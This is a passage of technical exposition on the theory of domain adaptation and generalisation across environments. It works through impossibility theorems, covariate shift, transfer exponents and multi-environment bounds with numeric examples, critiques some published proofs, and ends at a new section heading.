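Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) prove lower bounds of this kind in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*. The learner gets labelled examples from the training environment and unlabelled inputs from the test environment. It may use both samples in any way and return any classifier, including one outside the hypothesis class. It succeeds if, with probability at least 1 − δ, its test error is within ε of the lowest in the class. The sample sizes may depend on ε and δ, but the same sizes must suffice for all pairs of environments that satisfy the assumptions.

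The paper considers three assumptions, two at a time:

| Assumptions | Enough for learning? |
|---|---|
| Small divergence and small joint error | Yes, even for ERM on the training data alone |
| Small divergence and covariate shift | No |
| Small joint error and covariate shift | No |

The positive answer follows from upper bounds like Theorem 2. In the two negative cases, for every learner and every sample size, some labelling of the test inputs makes the learner's error at least 1/2 with probability at least 1/2. The covariate shift assumption, which many adaptation methods rely on, therefore cannot replace either of the other two assumptions.

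### The alternating points

The proof for small divergence and covariate shift uses an example that can be checked by counting. N test inputs and N training inputs alternate on a line, starting with a test input. Every test input has label 1 and every training input has label 0. The hypothesis class consists of threshold functions that output 1 below some value and 0 above it.

Covariate shift holds because no input occurs in both environments, which means a single rule that assigns 1 to the test inputs and 0 to the training inputs gives all the correct labels.

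The divergence is small, as it was for the interleaved grids in the previous section. In any interval the numbers of test and training inputs differ by at most one, so the divergence is 2/N.

The joint error is large. Suppose a cut-off has k test inputs and j training inputs below it. It is wrong on the N − k test inputs above it and on the j training inputs below it, so its two error rates add up to 1 − (k − j)/N. Since the inputs alternate, k − j is 0 or 1, and the smallest possible sum, which is the joint error, is 1 − 1/N. A cut-off without training errors has j = 0 and at most one test input below it, so it is wrong on at least N − 1 of the N test inputs. With N = 1,000, the divergence is 0.002 and the test error of such a cut-off is at least 99.9%.

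Theorem 2 bounds the test error of the classifier that always answers 0 by 0 + 1/N + (1 − 1/N) = 1. This classifier is wrong on every test input, so the bound is exact, even though it is vacuous.

The argument so far shows only that ERM fails. To cover every learner, the proof adds a second task with the same inputs and training labels, but with label 0 on all test inputs. Covariate shift still holds, and the divergence is the same. Any classifier the learner returns misclassifies each test input in exactly one of the two tasks, so its two test errors add up to 1 and at least one of them is 1/2 or more. Since any given sample has the same probability in both tasks, the learner's error is at least 1/2 with probability at least 1/2 in at least one of them.

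The joint error is 1 − 1/N in the first task and 0 in the second. The value of λ would identify the task, but the learner's data do not depend on λ.

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues argue that the problem remains even if the training environment gives the test inputs a very small weight instead of excluding them entirely, which is an extreme case. With unlimited data, the learner would eventually see the labels it needs. But if the test inputs have a total weight of 10⁻⁸ in the training environment, a million training records have at most a 1% chance of including even one of them. For any sample size, there is a weight so small that the learner will probably see none of these labels, so no sample size works for all environments.

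### Small joint error without small divergence

For the other negative case, suppose the class consists of age cut-offs, with healthy patients below and ill patients above. The training hospital has patients aged 20 to 50, all healthy, and the test clinic has patients aged 60 to 90. Everyone at the clinic is ill if the true cut-off is 55 and healthy if it is 95. Either way, one cut-off is correct in both places, so the joint error is 0 and covariate shift holds. The divergence has its maximum value of 2, and the training data are the same in both cases.

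The proof in the paper uses a more complicated pair of tasks, which also shows a danger of re-weighting the training data to resemble the test inputs. The training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with label 0 between 0.85 and 0.95 and label 1 elsewhere. The test inputs lie between 0.95 and 1. The class again consists of cut-offs that assign label 1 to inputs below them and label 0 to inputs above them.

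ERM chooses the cut-off 0.85, which misclassifies only 5% of the training inputs but predicts 0 on all test inputs. Re-weighting uses only the training examples above 0.95, which all have label 1, so it predicts 1 on all test inputs. If the test labels are 1, re-weighting is always right and ERM is always wrong, and the reverse holds if they are 0. The joint error is small in both cases (0.10 and 0.05). The proof interleaves training and test inputs in the interval from 0.95 to 1 so that covariate shift holds in both cases.

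The case against re-weighting is somewhat artificial because it requires neighbouring inputs to have opposite labels, but covariate shift allows this. When inputs have many measurements, the same input hardly ever occurs in both samples, so any labels are consistent with covariate shift.

### Sample sizes under much stronger assumptions

*On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David and Urner, 2012) keeps covariate shift but removes the lack of overlap by requiring a **weight ratio** of at least 1/2, so every input is at least half as common in training as in the test environment. In the version that Redko and colleagues report, the divergence is 0 and the class contains only two classifiers, "always 1" and "always 0". One of them makes no test errors, and a single labelled test example would show which.

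Without such an example, learning can still take an enormous amount of data. If there are |X| possible inputs, a learner that is to reach error ε with probability 1 − δ needs at least

√( (1 − 2(ε + δ)) · |X| )

examples in total, counting labelled training examples and unlabelled test inputs together. Here ε + δ must be below 1/2.

A case that meets all these conditions shows where the square root comes from. Suppose the training environment contains all inputs equally often, and the test environment contains only a randomly chosen half of them. The inputs in that half all have one label, and the rest have the other. The learner sees both labels equally often in training, and it can tell which one belongs to the test half only if one of its test inputs also occurs among its labelled training inputs. With s training examples and t test inputs, the expected number of matches is s·t/|X|, as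 in the birthday problem, so the learner needs about √|X| training examples and about √|X| test inputs.

There are 2⁷⁸⁴ possible black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels, so for ε = δ = 0.1 the lower bound is about 10¹¹⁸ examples. With unlimited data, the learner could record the label of every image and the error would disappear. The constant is therefore zero in the limit, but no real data set comes near that limit.

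Smoother labels reduce the number of examples needed, but it still grows exponentially with the number of measurements. Redko and colleagues give a version of the lower bound for inputs made up of d measurements between 0 and 1, where inputs with different labels are at least 1/L apart. In this version, (L + 1)^d replaces |X|. For L = 3 and the same ε and δ, the lower bound is about 800,000 examples with 20 measurements and about 10³⁰ with 100.

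Ben-David and Urner also prove upper bounds that almost match. Most of the examples can be unlabelled test inputs, and the number of labelled training examples needed then depends on the VC dimension in the usual way. In the example above, the learner can tell from enough unlabelled inputs which half the test environment uses, and can learn that half's label from a few labelled training examples in it.

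### Where the constant is slack

The impossibility theorems concern the worst pair of environments that the assumptions allow, so they do not imply that learning fails whenever the divergence or the joint error is large.

Suppose all training images come from scanner A and all test images from scanner B. In both environments, half of the patients have a measurement above some limit, and exactly those patients are ill. The class contains three models:

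- "ill if the measurement is above the limit";
- "always healthy";
- "ill if the image comes from scanner B".

"Always healthy" and the scanner model agree on every training record and disagree on every test record, so the divergence is 2, the maximum. The joint error is 0 because the measurement model is always right. Theorem 2 therefore gives the measurement model a bound of 0 + 1 + 0 = 1, although its error is 0 in both environments. The two models that cause the divergence are wrong on half of the training patients, so ERM will not choose them given enough records. After twenty records, the chance that they still fit the data perfectly is about one in a million.

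If we add a fourth model that follows the measurement on scanner A and predicts the opposite on scanner B, the divergence is still 2 and the joint error is still 0, so Theorem 2 gives the same value as before. But the new model also fits the training data perfectly, and it is wrong on every test patient. ERM could return either this model or the measurement model, so the constant, which was pure slack with three models, now reflects an error that can occur.

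A distance that compares only models with low training error can distinguish these two cases. *Help Me Help You* (2024) describes such localised versions of several common distances. With three models, only the measurement model has a training error below 1/2, so the localised distance is 0. With four models, two have training errors below 1/2 and they disagree on every test record, so the distance is again at its maximum.

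The **transfer exponent** goes further and compares errors directly. It is a number ρ such that, for every classifier in the class,

excess risk in T ≤ C · (excess risk in S)^(1/ρ)

for some constant C. If the inequality holds, the excess test risk goes to zero as the learner approaches the best training classifier. According to *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for MultiTask Learning* (2020), n training examples are then worth about n^(1/ρ) test examples. With ρ = 2, for example, 10,000 training records are worth about 100 records from the test environment.

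Suppose training inputs are uniform between 0 and 2, test inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, and the correct cut-off is 0.5 in both environments. Half the divergence is 0.5, because the interval from 0 to 1 contains all the test inputs but only half the training inputs. Theorem 2 therefore never guarantees a test error below 50%. But a misplaced cut-off has at most twice the error rate in the test environment that it has in training, so ρ = 1 and C = 2. If the learner places its cut-off at the largest training input below 0.5, its expected test error after a thousand examples is about 0.2%.

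The joint error λ can also make the bound loose. Suppose the two environments have the same inputs, but an annotator has flipped 40% of the training labels at random. With enough data, ERM still finds the correct cut-off, because the correct label is in the majority everywhere. If the test labels are clean, the test error is 0. Theorem 2 gives a bound of 0.4 + 0 + 0.4 = 0.8, because the flipped labels add to both the training error and λ.

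### Worst case and average case

The constant is often partly a real limit and partly slack in the proof. *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Dong, Liu and Mao, 2025) replaces the worst case with an average over tasks. It assumes that a known distribution generates the training inputs, the test inputs and the labelling rule. The best learner then gives each test input its most probable label, given all the observed data. That learner's average error is the exact limit for that distribution of tasks.

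In one of their examples, the test inputs are uniform between −1 and 1, and the correct cut-off is equally likely to lie anywhere in that range. The training inputs are uniform between −2 and 2 except for a gap around 0. We can calculate several limits for two sizes of the gap, assuming unlimited data:

| | Gap from −1 to 1 | Gap from −0.5 to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Bound from Theorem 2 | 1 | 0.67 |
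| Worst error of a cut-off that fits the training data | 1 | 0.5 |
| Lowest worst-case error any learner can guarantee | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Average error of the best learner | 0.25 | 0.06 |

With the wider gap, the bound is exact for a learner that may choose any cut-off that makes no training errors. Such a learner might choose −1 when the correct value is 1. A learner that takes the middle of the gap is wrong on at most half of the test inputs. No learner can guarantee less than that, because correct values of −1 and 1 fit the training data equally well. Its average error over all correct values is a quarter. With the narrower gap, the average is about a tenth of the bound, partly because half of the possible cut-offs now lie where the training data reveal them.

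Knowing more about how the environments are related can remove the limit entirely. In another example by Dong, Liu and Mao, the training inputs lie on a vertical line through the origin and the test inputs lie on a parallel line. The boundary between the labels passes through the origin and the midpoint of the test inputs. The divergence is at its maximum, but a learner that uses this geometry can estimate the midpoint from unlabelled test inputs, then determine which side has label 1 from one labelled training example that is not at the origin. Its error therefore tends to zero. Theorem 2 cannot reflect this because it makes no assumption that links the labels to the position of the test inputs.

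### Do bounds without λ remove the constant?

Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, replace λ with a direct comparison of the two labelling rules:

R_T(h) ≤ R_S(h) + d(S, T) + min{ E_S|f_S − f_T|, E_T|f_S − f_T| }.

For classifiers that output 0 or 1, d(S, T) is half the HΔH-divergence. The last term is the one in Theorem 1 and does not depend on the hypothesis class. Under covariate shift it is zero, so Zhao and colleagues conclude that low training error and similar input distributions are sufficient in that case.

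The alternating points contradict this conclusion. Covariate shift holds, "always 0" makes no training errors, and d(S, T) is 1/N. The formula therefore bounds the test error by 1/N, but the actual error is 1. The proof goes wrong when it applies d(S, T) to the disagreement between h and a labelling rule. The distance covers only disagreements between members of the class, and a rule that alternates between 0 and 1 is outside the class because it is not a cut-off.

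We can repair the bound in two ways. If we add the alternating rule to the class, it disagrees with "always 0" on every test input and on no training input, so d(S, T) rises from 1/N to 1. Alternatively, we can describe the training labels by the rule "always 0" and the test labels by the rule "always 1", which are both cut-offs. Then d(S, T) stays at 1/N, but the label term is 1 because the two rules disagree everywhere. Either repair only moves the constant to another term. The first also makes the distance impossible to estimate from unlabelled inputs, because it depends on the unknown labelling rule.

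The new bound removes one kind of slack. When the two environments are identical, its limit on the best classifier's error equals that classifier's actual error rate, while the limit from Theorem 2 is three times as high.

The advantage is smaller in the paper's comparison example. Training inputs are uniform between −1 and 0, with label 1 above −0.5. Test inputs are uniform between 1 and 2, with label 1 below 1.5. Each classifier outputs 0 on one interval and 1 elsewhere. Zhao and colleagues give 1/2 for their label term and 1 for λ. But the classifier that outputs 0 only between −1 and −0.5 makes no training errors and misclassifies half of the test inputs, so λ is also at most 1/2. Both bounds are vacuous here anyway, because the distance is at its maximum.

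The cross-errors that Wang and Mao offer as a substitute for λ are the same as this label term when labels contain no noise.

### When the constant vanishes

The simplest sufficient conditions are covariate shift, a positive weight ratio and a class that contains the correct labelling. Let w be the weight ratio, so that no input is more than 1/w times as common in the test environment as in training. Every classifier then satisfies

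R_T(h) ≤ R_S(h)/w,

because each input on which it errs contributes at most 1/w times as much to the test error as to the training error. Ben-David (2012), in *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation*, points out that any learner whose training-environment error goes to zero therefore also succeeds in the test environment, without any test data. If w = 0.1, a risk of 0.1% in the training environment guarantees a test error of at most 1%. The shift multiplies the sampling error but adds no constant.

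With noisy labels, we can apply the same argument to excess risk. Applied to total risk, the formula gives a useless limit of at least 50% when 5% of labels are wrong everywhere and w = 0.1. Under covariate shift, predicting the less likely label of an input raises the probability of error on that input by the same amount in both environments. If the class contains the rule that always predicts the more likely label, the excess test risk is therefore at most 1/w times the excess training risk, and it still goes to zero. In the terms of *Help Me Help You*, a bounded density ratio gives a transfer exponent of 1, with the largest ratio as the constant C.

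The class has to suit the training environment as well as the test environment. In the example with two constant classifiers, one was perfect in the test environment, but both were wrong on half of the training data. That is why the learner needed about √|X| examples despite a weight ratio of 1/2.

A class that fits neither group of patients exactly can leave a constant that no amount of training data removes. Redko and colleagues report a construction that we can illustrate with the blood value from the previous section, for which both low and high readings indicate illness. Low, middle and high readings each make up a third of the training data. At the test clinic, half of the patients have middle readings, and the other half either all have low readings or all have high readings. The learner has no data from the clinic and must return a single cut-off.

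No single cut-off classifies all three groups correctly, so the learner must misclassify one. If it misclassifies the low readings, it is wrong on half of the patients at a clinic that has low readings. Misclassifying the high readings causes the same error rate at the other kind of clinic, and misclassifying the middle readings causes it at both. Yet each clinic has a cut-off that makes no errors there. The learner therefore cannot guarantee an excess risk below 0.5, even though covariate shift holds and no group is more than 1.5 times as common at the clinic as in training. With two cut-offs, the class would contain the correct labelling and the constant would be zero.

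A learner that isn't tied to a fixed class can label each test input like its nearest training input. If w is the weight ratio over small regions, labels are free of noise and inputs with different labels are at least 1/L apart, Ben-David gives a limit on the expected test error of

(4L√d / w) · m^(−1/(d+1)),

where m is the number of training examples and d the number of measurements. There is no constant term, but the rate is very slow. For w = 0.5 and L = 3, the formula guarantees an error of 10% after 39 million examples with two measurements and after about 5·10³¹ with ten. With a fixed class the cost is lower, but *PAC Learning Guarantees Under Covariate Shift* (2018) warns that even a bounded shift could easily require orders of magnitude more data than no shift.

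*On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning* (2020) points out that a transfer exponent can exist even if the training and test inputs do not overlap. Suppose the class consists of straight lines through the origin, the training inputs lie evenly on a small circle around the origin, and the test inputs lie evenly on a larger one. Every line then makes the same proportion of errors on both circles. *Marginal Singularity, and the Benefits of Labels in Covariate-Shift* (2018), by contrast, finds that for learners without such a class, labelled training data bring little benefit beyond better constant factors if part of the test environment lies outside the training environment. In the circle example, the training data are informative about the larger circle because the class is restricted to straight lines. If the true boundary is curved, data from the small circle may not reveal it.

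## Does the constant disappear with more training environments?

In the previous section, the learner had one training environment, and the constant came from what that environment's data did not determine. For example, when the training inputs had a gap between −1 and 1, the learner could not locate a cut-off inside the gap. It could have done so with a second environment that had inputs there. New environments can therefore reduce a constant that more data from the old one does not reduce. How much they help depends on how the test environment is related to the training environments, and any theorem has to assume some relation. The most common assumption is that the training and test environments are all random draws from one population.

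### Environments as a random sample

A meta-distribution is a probability distribution over environments. The learner receives E independent draws from it, with n labelled examples from each, and the test environment is one more independent draw. Blanchard, Lee and Scott introduced this setting in 2011. In their motivating problem, as Dwork and colleagues describe it, each patient is an environment with its own distribution of cell measurements, and a program trained on some patients has to recognise cell types such as lymphocytes in a new patient.

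Let R̄(h) be the average risk of a model h over the meta-distribution, R_j(h) its risk in training environment j, and R̂(h) its average loss on all the training data. The gap between what the learner wants to know and what it can measure has two parts:

R̄(h) − R̂(h) = [R̄(h) − (1/E) Σ R_j(h)] + [(1/E) Σ R_j(h) − R̂(h)].

The first bracket is the sampling error across environments, and the second is the sampling error within them. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of independent numbers between 0 and 1 can stray from its expected value. The first bracket involves E such numbers and the second involves nE. For one model chosen in advance, this gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

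R̄(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √( ln(2/δ) / (2E) ) + √( ln(2/δ) / (2nE) ).

With unlimited examples per environment, the last term disappears and the first bracket can use the whole failure probability δ, which leaves √(ln(1/δ)/(2E)). At 95% confidence this is 0.71 for three environments, 0.55 for five and 0.07 for 300. When E is small, this term can't be made much smaller. For example, if a model fails on every patient at 63% of hospitals and makes no errors at the rest, there is a 5% chance that three randomly chosen hospitals will show no errors.

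Three, five and 300 are realistic numbers of environments. In *Lost Domain Generalization Is a Natural Consequence of Lack of Training Domains*, Wang, Wu and Zhang (2024) count three to six environments in each data set of DomainBed, a common benchmark. They count 323 in iWildCam, a collection of wildlife photographs in which each camera is an environment.

Outside knowledge of how much a model's risk varies between hospitals can shrink the term. If the risk differs by at most 0.2 between any two hospitals, Hoeffding's inequality gives a gap one fifth as large, or 0.14 for three hospitals. The 0.2 limit has to come from outside knowledge because data from three hospitals cannot establish it.

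### The average risk of ERM

For ERM, the bound has to hold for every model in the class at once, as it does with a single environment. Most papers on this setting use the Rademacher complexity instead of the VC dimension. The Rademacher complexity measures how well the best-fitting model in the class matches random plus or minus signs assigned to the examples, averaged over draws of the signs. For typical classes, it falls in proportion to one over the square root of the number of examples.

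Gouk, Bohdal and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limitations of General Purpose Domain Generalisation Methods*, apply this measure at both levels. On average over the draw of the training data, the excess risk of ERM is at most

2 · (complexity on nE examples) + 2 · (complexity on E environments),

where the second complexity treats each environment as a single example and the model's risk there as its output. As in the bound of Li and colleagues, the comparison is with the best single model, and the rate is 1/√(nE) + 1/√E.

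That second complexity is never larger than the ordinary complexity on one example from each environment. So each environment counts as at least one example, however similar its records are. The VC formula from the first section gives a linear classifier on ten measurements a sampling term of 0.198 with 10,000 independent examples. One record from each of 10,000 hospitals gives the same guarantee, but with only 300 hospitals the term rises to 0.89, which is close to useless.

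A hundred records from each hospital will usually do better than one, but Gouk and colleagues prove a lower bound showing that they need not. The bound combines two extreme cases. In one, all environments are identical, so the learner has nE independent examples. In the other, each environment consists of one example repeated n times, so the learner has only E independent examples, however large n is. No learner can guarantee a better rate than 1/√(nE) + 1/√E across both cases. If the complexity falls exactly as one over the square root of the sample size, the upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of about ten. The environments in the lower bound all share one labelling rule, so assuming that environments differ only by covariate shift does not improve the rate.

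Gouk and colleagues conclude that no general-purpose method can substantially outperform ERM. Their result concerns the average risk for the worst population of environments that the assumptions allow. A method that uses correct knowledge about a particular population can still do better, and they examine two kinds of knowledge that change the bound.

If any model's risk can differ by at most σ between two environments, the excess risk of ERM is at most σ plus a term for ordinary sampling error, even with a single training environment. Suppose every hospital draws between 40% and 60% of its patients from one demographic group and the rest from another, and patients within a group are alike everywhere. Then σ is at most 0.2. Increasing the number of training environments E does not reduce σ, but the earlier bound still applies, so the guarantee improves again with enough hospitals.

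The other is a limit ρ on how many times more common any case can be in one environment than in another. Under covariate shift, the excess risk is then at most ρ times the sampling error for nE examples, plus a constant equal to (ρ − 1) times the training error. If ρ = 2 and the training error is 5%, the constant is 0.05. If the class contains the correct labelling and the labels have no noise, the constant is zero and one environment is enough. The positive weight ratio in the previous section has the same effect.

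Gouk and colleagues also state a version of their main bound that is meant to hold with high probability for a single draw of the training data. Its confidence term falls like 1/√(nE), with no separate term for the number of environments, which cannot be right. Suppose the class contains only one model, which is always right in half of all environments and always wrong in the other half. A single model has zero complexity, so with unlimited n the bound would put the average risk no higher than the observed training error. The true average risk is 0.5, but in half of all random draws of three environments, the model fails in at most one, so the observed error is 0 or 1/3. The proof controls the average effect of drawing environments but omits the variation around that average. The theorem of Li and colleagues includes the missing term, 3·√(ln(2/δ)/(2E)), which is 0.26 for 300 environments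 at 95% confidence.

The split into two levels also matters for checking a model. Li and colleagues point out that testing on held-out patients from the training hospitals underestimates the average risk, because it measures only the second bracket. Measuring the first requires holding out entire hospitals.

### A guarantee for most environments

A model with a low average risk can still fail at some hospitals. Li and colleagues use Cantelli's inequality to turn a bound on the average into a guarantee for most environments. In at least a share 1 − κ of environments, the risk exceeds its average by no more than √((1 − κ)/κ) standard deviations. If the error averages 5% across hospitals with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, it is at most 18% in at least 95% of them. But the learner needs to know the standard deviation across all hospitals, and a handful of training hospitals gives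 a poor estimate of it.

Dwork and colleagues aim directly for such a guarantee, namely that the error exceeds a threshold τ, such as 30%, in at most a share γ of environments. They assume that some model in the class has an error below τ by a margin α in every environment. They make no other assumption about how the environments are related, such as covariate shift.

Pooled ERM can miss such a model. In an example they give, one model has an error of 0.3 in every environment, while another has an error of 0 in half of the environments and 0.5 in the other half. The second has the lower average, 0.25, so ERM tends to choose it, although it is no better than guessing in half of the environments. More training environments make this worse, because the second model's average error across them is more likely to be close to 0.25. ERM picks it at least half of the time with five training environments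 and 97% of the time with a hundred.

Their algorithm, min-max ERM, chooses the model with the lowest error in its worst training environment:

ĥ = argmin over h of max over j of R̂_j(h),

where R̂_j(h) is the average loss of h on the data from environment j. In the example, this rule goes wrong only if all E training environments happen to be of the kind where the second model is perfect. With ten environments the probability of this is about one in a thousand. The price is a higher average error, 0.3 instead of 0.25, so this does not contradict the result that ERM is nearly optimal for the average.

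#### The domain shattering dimension

How many environments the learner needs depends on how freely the models in the class can succeed in some environments and fail in others. Dwork and colleagues measure this with the **domain shattering dimension**. It is the largest k for which there are k environments such that, for every subset of them, some model in the class has an error below τ − α in each environment in the subset and above τ in each of the rest. The definition follows that of the VC dimension, with environments in place of inputs and success or failure in place of labels.

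Take τ = 30% and α = 20 percentage points, so a model succeeds below 10% and fails above 30%. Suppose the class has four models with these errors:

| Model | Hospital 1 | Hospital 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 5% |
| B | 5% | 40% |
| C | 40% | 5% |
| D | 40% | 40% |

Every combination of success and failure occurs, so the dimension for these two hospitals is 2. If an error of 50% were acceptable, no model would fail at either hospital and the dimension would be 0. The dimension can also be 0 for a very flexible class, for example if the models differ only in their predictions for adults and all the hospitals are children's hospitals. Every model then has the same error at any given hospital, so seeing a hospital doesn't help the learner choose between models.

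The upper bound states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, min-max ERM exceeds the error τ in a share of environments of order at most

(k · log²E + log(1/δ)) / E.

The proof has three steps:

1. The learner estimates the error of every model in every training environment to within ε. Some model has an error of at most τ − α − 2ε everywhere, so the chosen model has a true error below τ − α in every training environment.
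2. Each model now assigns every environment one of three outcomes: success, failure, or undetermined if the error lies between τ − α and τ. The chosen model succeeds in all training environments.
3. Suppose a model fails in more than a share γ of all environments. If one draws 2E environments and splits them at random, the chance that all of its failures land in the second half is at most (1 − γ/4)^E. The dimension k limits how many patterns of success and failure the class can produce on 2E environments, so one can add up these chances over all patterns.

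The bound falls like 1/E, faster than the 1/√E rate for the average risk, because the class contains a model that succeeds in every environment, although its error need not be zero in any of them. Similarly, the excess risk in the first section fell like d/n if the class contained a perfect model.

The theorem doesn't specify its constant factor, but a finite list of candidate models allows an exact calculation. A model that fails in a share γ of environments passes in all E randomly chosen ones with probability (1 − γ)^E. With M candidates, the probability that at least one such model passes in all E is at most M(1 − γ)^E. The table compares the resulting bound with the Hoeffding term for the average risk, at 95% confidence and with unlimited data per environment. The last two columns apply to a model that stayed below the threshold in every training environment.

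| Training environments | Gap in average risk, one model | Gap in average risk, 1,000 candidates | Share that may fail, one model | Share that may fail, 1,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.71 | above 1 | 63% | 96% |
| 5 | 0.55 | 1.00 | 45% | 86% |
| 30 | 0.22 | 0.41 | 9.5% | 28% |
| 300 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 1.0% | 3.2% |

With three to five environments, neither guarantee is very useful. With 300, a hospital choosing among a thousand candidate models can rule out a failure rate above about one in thirty sites.

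#### How tight is the bound?

Dwork and colleagues prove a lower bound of order (k + log(1/δ))/E, which matches the upper bound except for the factor log²E. The lower bound cannot hold for every family of environments. If no two environments share inputs, a learner given the family may be able to pick the best model for all of them without any data.

The proof therefore enlarges the family slightly. For each of the k environments in the definition, it adds a twin that mixes easy cases, which every model gets right, with the original cases under reversed labels. A model that does well in the original does badly in the twin. Only one environment from each pair is used, and a learner that has seen neither cannot tell which it will face. The lower bound also uses a stricter threshold than τ. For τ = 0.3 and α = 0.1, the learner needs about k/γ environments to keep the error below 0.22, while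 the upper bound shows that slightly more are enough to keep it below 0.3. The two bounds nearly settle the question, but a gap remains between their thresholds.

Dwork and colleagues show that the dimension k is at most of order d·log(1/α), where d is the VC dimension, so k is finite whenever d is. The argument starts from k environments that the class can split in every way, which requires 2^k models. Any two of these models differ in risk by more than α in at least one environment. A sample of order k/α² from each environment is enough to tell all the models apart, so they must label the combined sample in 2^k different ways. A class of VC dimension d can label N points in only about (eN/d)^d ways, which limits k.

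No better general limit exists. Even single cut-offs, with VC dimension 1, can split ten environments in every way if the margin α is as small as 0.0002. The construction alternates the labels along a line, so the error moves just above and below 0.3 as the cut-off shifts. For a margin of practical size, the number of environments grows at most in proportion to the VC dimension and can be far smaller. For example, if every hospital closely resembles one of four types, k is at most 4. Dwork and colleagues caution that the dimension, like the VC dimension, is generally hard to compute, so it is more useful for understanding what drives the number of environments than for calculating that number.

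### When environments disagree about the labels

In the lower bound of Gouk and colleagues, environments have different inputs and the same labelling rule. Wang, Wu and Zhang obtain a similar rate from the opposite situation. In their hard case, all environments share the same m inputs, and each environment assigns every input a label by tossing a biased coin. The learner sees all the labels in each training environment, as if n were infinite, and looks for the labelling that is right most often across the population. Let b be the difference between the probabilities of the two labels. For a class that can label the m inputs in every way, and for E at least as large as its VC dimension, the excess risk of any learner in the worst case is at least

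c · min{ (m − 1)/(E·b), √((m − 1)/E) },

where c is an unspecified constant.

For example, suppose 60% of hospitals record a certain borderline finding as a disease and 40% do not, so b = 0.2. A learner that follows the majority among five training hospitals gets the wrong answer 32% of the time. More patients per hospital would not change this, because each hospital counts as one vote. With 101 hospitals, the majority is wrong only about 2% of the time. A wrong answer raises the average error on this finding from 40% to 60%, so the average excess risk falls from 6.3 percentage points with five hospitals to 0.4 with 101.

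The 40% error remains with more training hospitals because no single model can agree with hospitals that contradict each other, although a separate model for each hospital would make no errors. The constant is the lowest average risk of one shared model minus the average of the lowest risks in each environment, and it depends on neither n nor E. It was 0.5 in the linear example of the first section, where slopes of 1 and −1 were equally common. Upper and lower bounds on excess risk omit this constant because they compare the learner with the best shared model, but it is still part of the error that users experience.

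Label noise sets a similar lower limit on error. Wang, Wu and Zhang trained on a version of ColoredMNIST, a data set of coloured digits, in which a quarter of the labels were flipped. ERM's test accuracy rose from 67% with four environments to 74% with 192, just below the 75% maximum that the flipped labels allow.

### More records or more hospitals?

Zheng asks how many examples each environment needs before the learner can rely on the number of environments alone. The proposed answer has the form

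n ≥ A/E + B,

where A and B depend on the desired accuracy and the complexity of the class. With the values that Zheng uses for illustration and a target of 0.05, it becomes n ≥ 3,684/E + 100. Three environments would need 1,328 examples each and 300 would need 112 each, and no number of environments would bring the requirement below 100.

The formula depends on the proof questioned in the first section. In Theorem 2, Zheng bounds the training losses of models fitted separately to each environment, then claims that the average training loss of the pooled minimiser ĥ is no higher than theirs. The inequality should be reversed, because each separate model has the lowest training loss in the class for its own environment. Zheng justifies the step by noting that no single model has a lower pooled loss than ĥ, but then substitutes a different model for each environment, which the definition of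 ĥ does not allow.

For the first section's two environments with opposite labels, the theorem implies that the excess training loss of ĥ goes to zero as n grows, but it actually stays at one half. The same step appears in Zheng's Theorem 4, and both theorems on test error depend on it. Once the bounds include a term for the disagreement among the training environments, large n and E no longer guarantee a small error, even if the test environments match the training ones perfectly.

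The formula for n also gives too small a value, because Zheng drops a positive term when solving for it. Three environments with 1,328 examples each meet the criterion, but the bound is 0.07 instead of the target of 0.05. Reaching 0.05 takes about 2,650 examples per environment.

The minimum of 100 examples per environment is also an artefact, at least for pooled ERM, because it comes from fitting a separate model to each environment, which ERM never does. One record from each of many hospitals is an ordinary random sample from the whole population, and ERM on such a sample approaches the best shared model.

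For the average risk, a fixed number of records therefore gives the smallest bound when it is spread over as many environments as possible. With 30,000 records and one fixed model, the two-level bound at the start of this section gives a gap of 0.79 for three hospitals with 10,000 records each, 0.26 for 30 hospitals with 1,000 each, and 0.09 for 300 hospitals with 100 each. This comparison ignores the cost of recruiting a hospital, which may be much higher than the cost of another record.

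Min-max ERM needs many records per environment because it relies on knowing the error in each one. By Hoeffding's inequality, estimating a single model's error to within 0.05 at all of 300 hospitals, with 95% confidence, takes about 1,900 records from each. A budget of 30,000 records would cover only 22 hospitals at that precision, and a class of many models would require still more data. How many records are enough therefore depends on whether the goal is a low average error or a tolerable error almost everywhere.

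### Can the geometry of environments speed this up?

In the two-level bound, exchanging one training environment for another can change the average training risk by up to 1/E. If environments are known to lie close together, the change is smaller and the bound improves. Wang and colleagues, in their 2026 paper on Rademacher complexity, derive such an improvement from the geometry of a model's internal features. They replace 1/E with

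2√2 / (E · Inv · √K).

Inv is large when every environment's feature distribution is close to the reference distribution, which is the average over all environments. K is a lower bound on the curvature of the feature space together with that reference distribution. A large K means that probability cannot be spread very far, so two environments with similar densities are also close in Wasserstein distance. If the loss changes only gradually with the features, their risks are also close.

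For a loss between 0 and 1, the ordinary limit of 1/E already applies, so the new one helps only if K·Inv² exceeds 8. Suppose the reference population has equal numbers of children and adults. If no hospital's split is more uneven than 75% to 25%, Inv is 2 and K must exceed 2. If some hospitals treat only children, Inv is 1 and K must exceed 8. With Inv = 2 and K = 32, the new limit is a quarter of the ordinary one, which shrinks the confidence term as much as having 16 times as many environments would. Shrinking the feature space does not produce this gain by itself, because halving all distances quadruples K but also makes the same classifier's loss change twice as fast with distance, and the two effects cancel.

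The confidence term still falls like 1/√E, so curvature changes its size but not its rate. The bound also has a term of its own that stays constant as E grows. The proof handles each environment's sampling error separately, so this term is of order 1/√n, rather than the 1/√(nE) in the two-level bound. With 100 records per hospital and 95% confidence, it is 0.46 for any number of hospitals. This is larger than necessary because the errors of different hospitals largely cancel in the average.

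The assumptions about test environments are strong. Test environments must come from the same restricted meta-distribution as the training environments. All environments must share one labelling rule, and none may contain cases that are impossible under the reference distribution. The theorem therefore describes how quickly a learner gains information about a population of similar environments, and does not cover a test environment unlike them.

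### Test environments from outside the population

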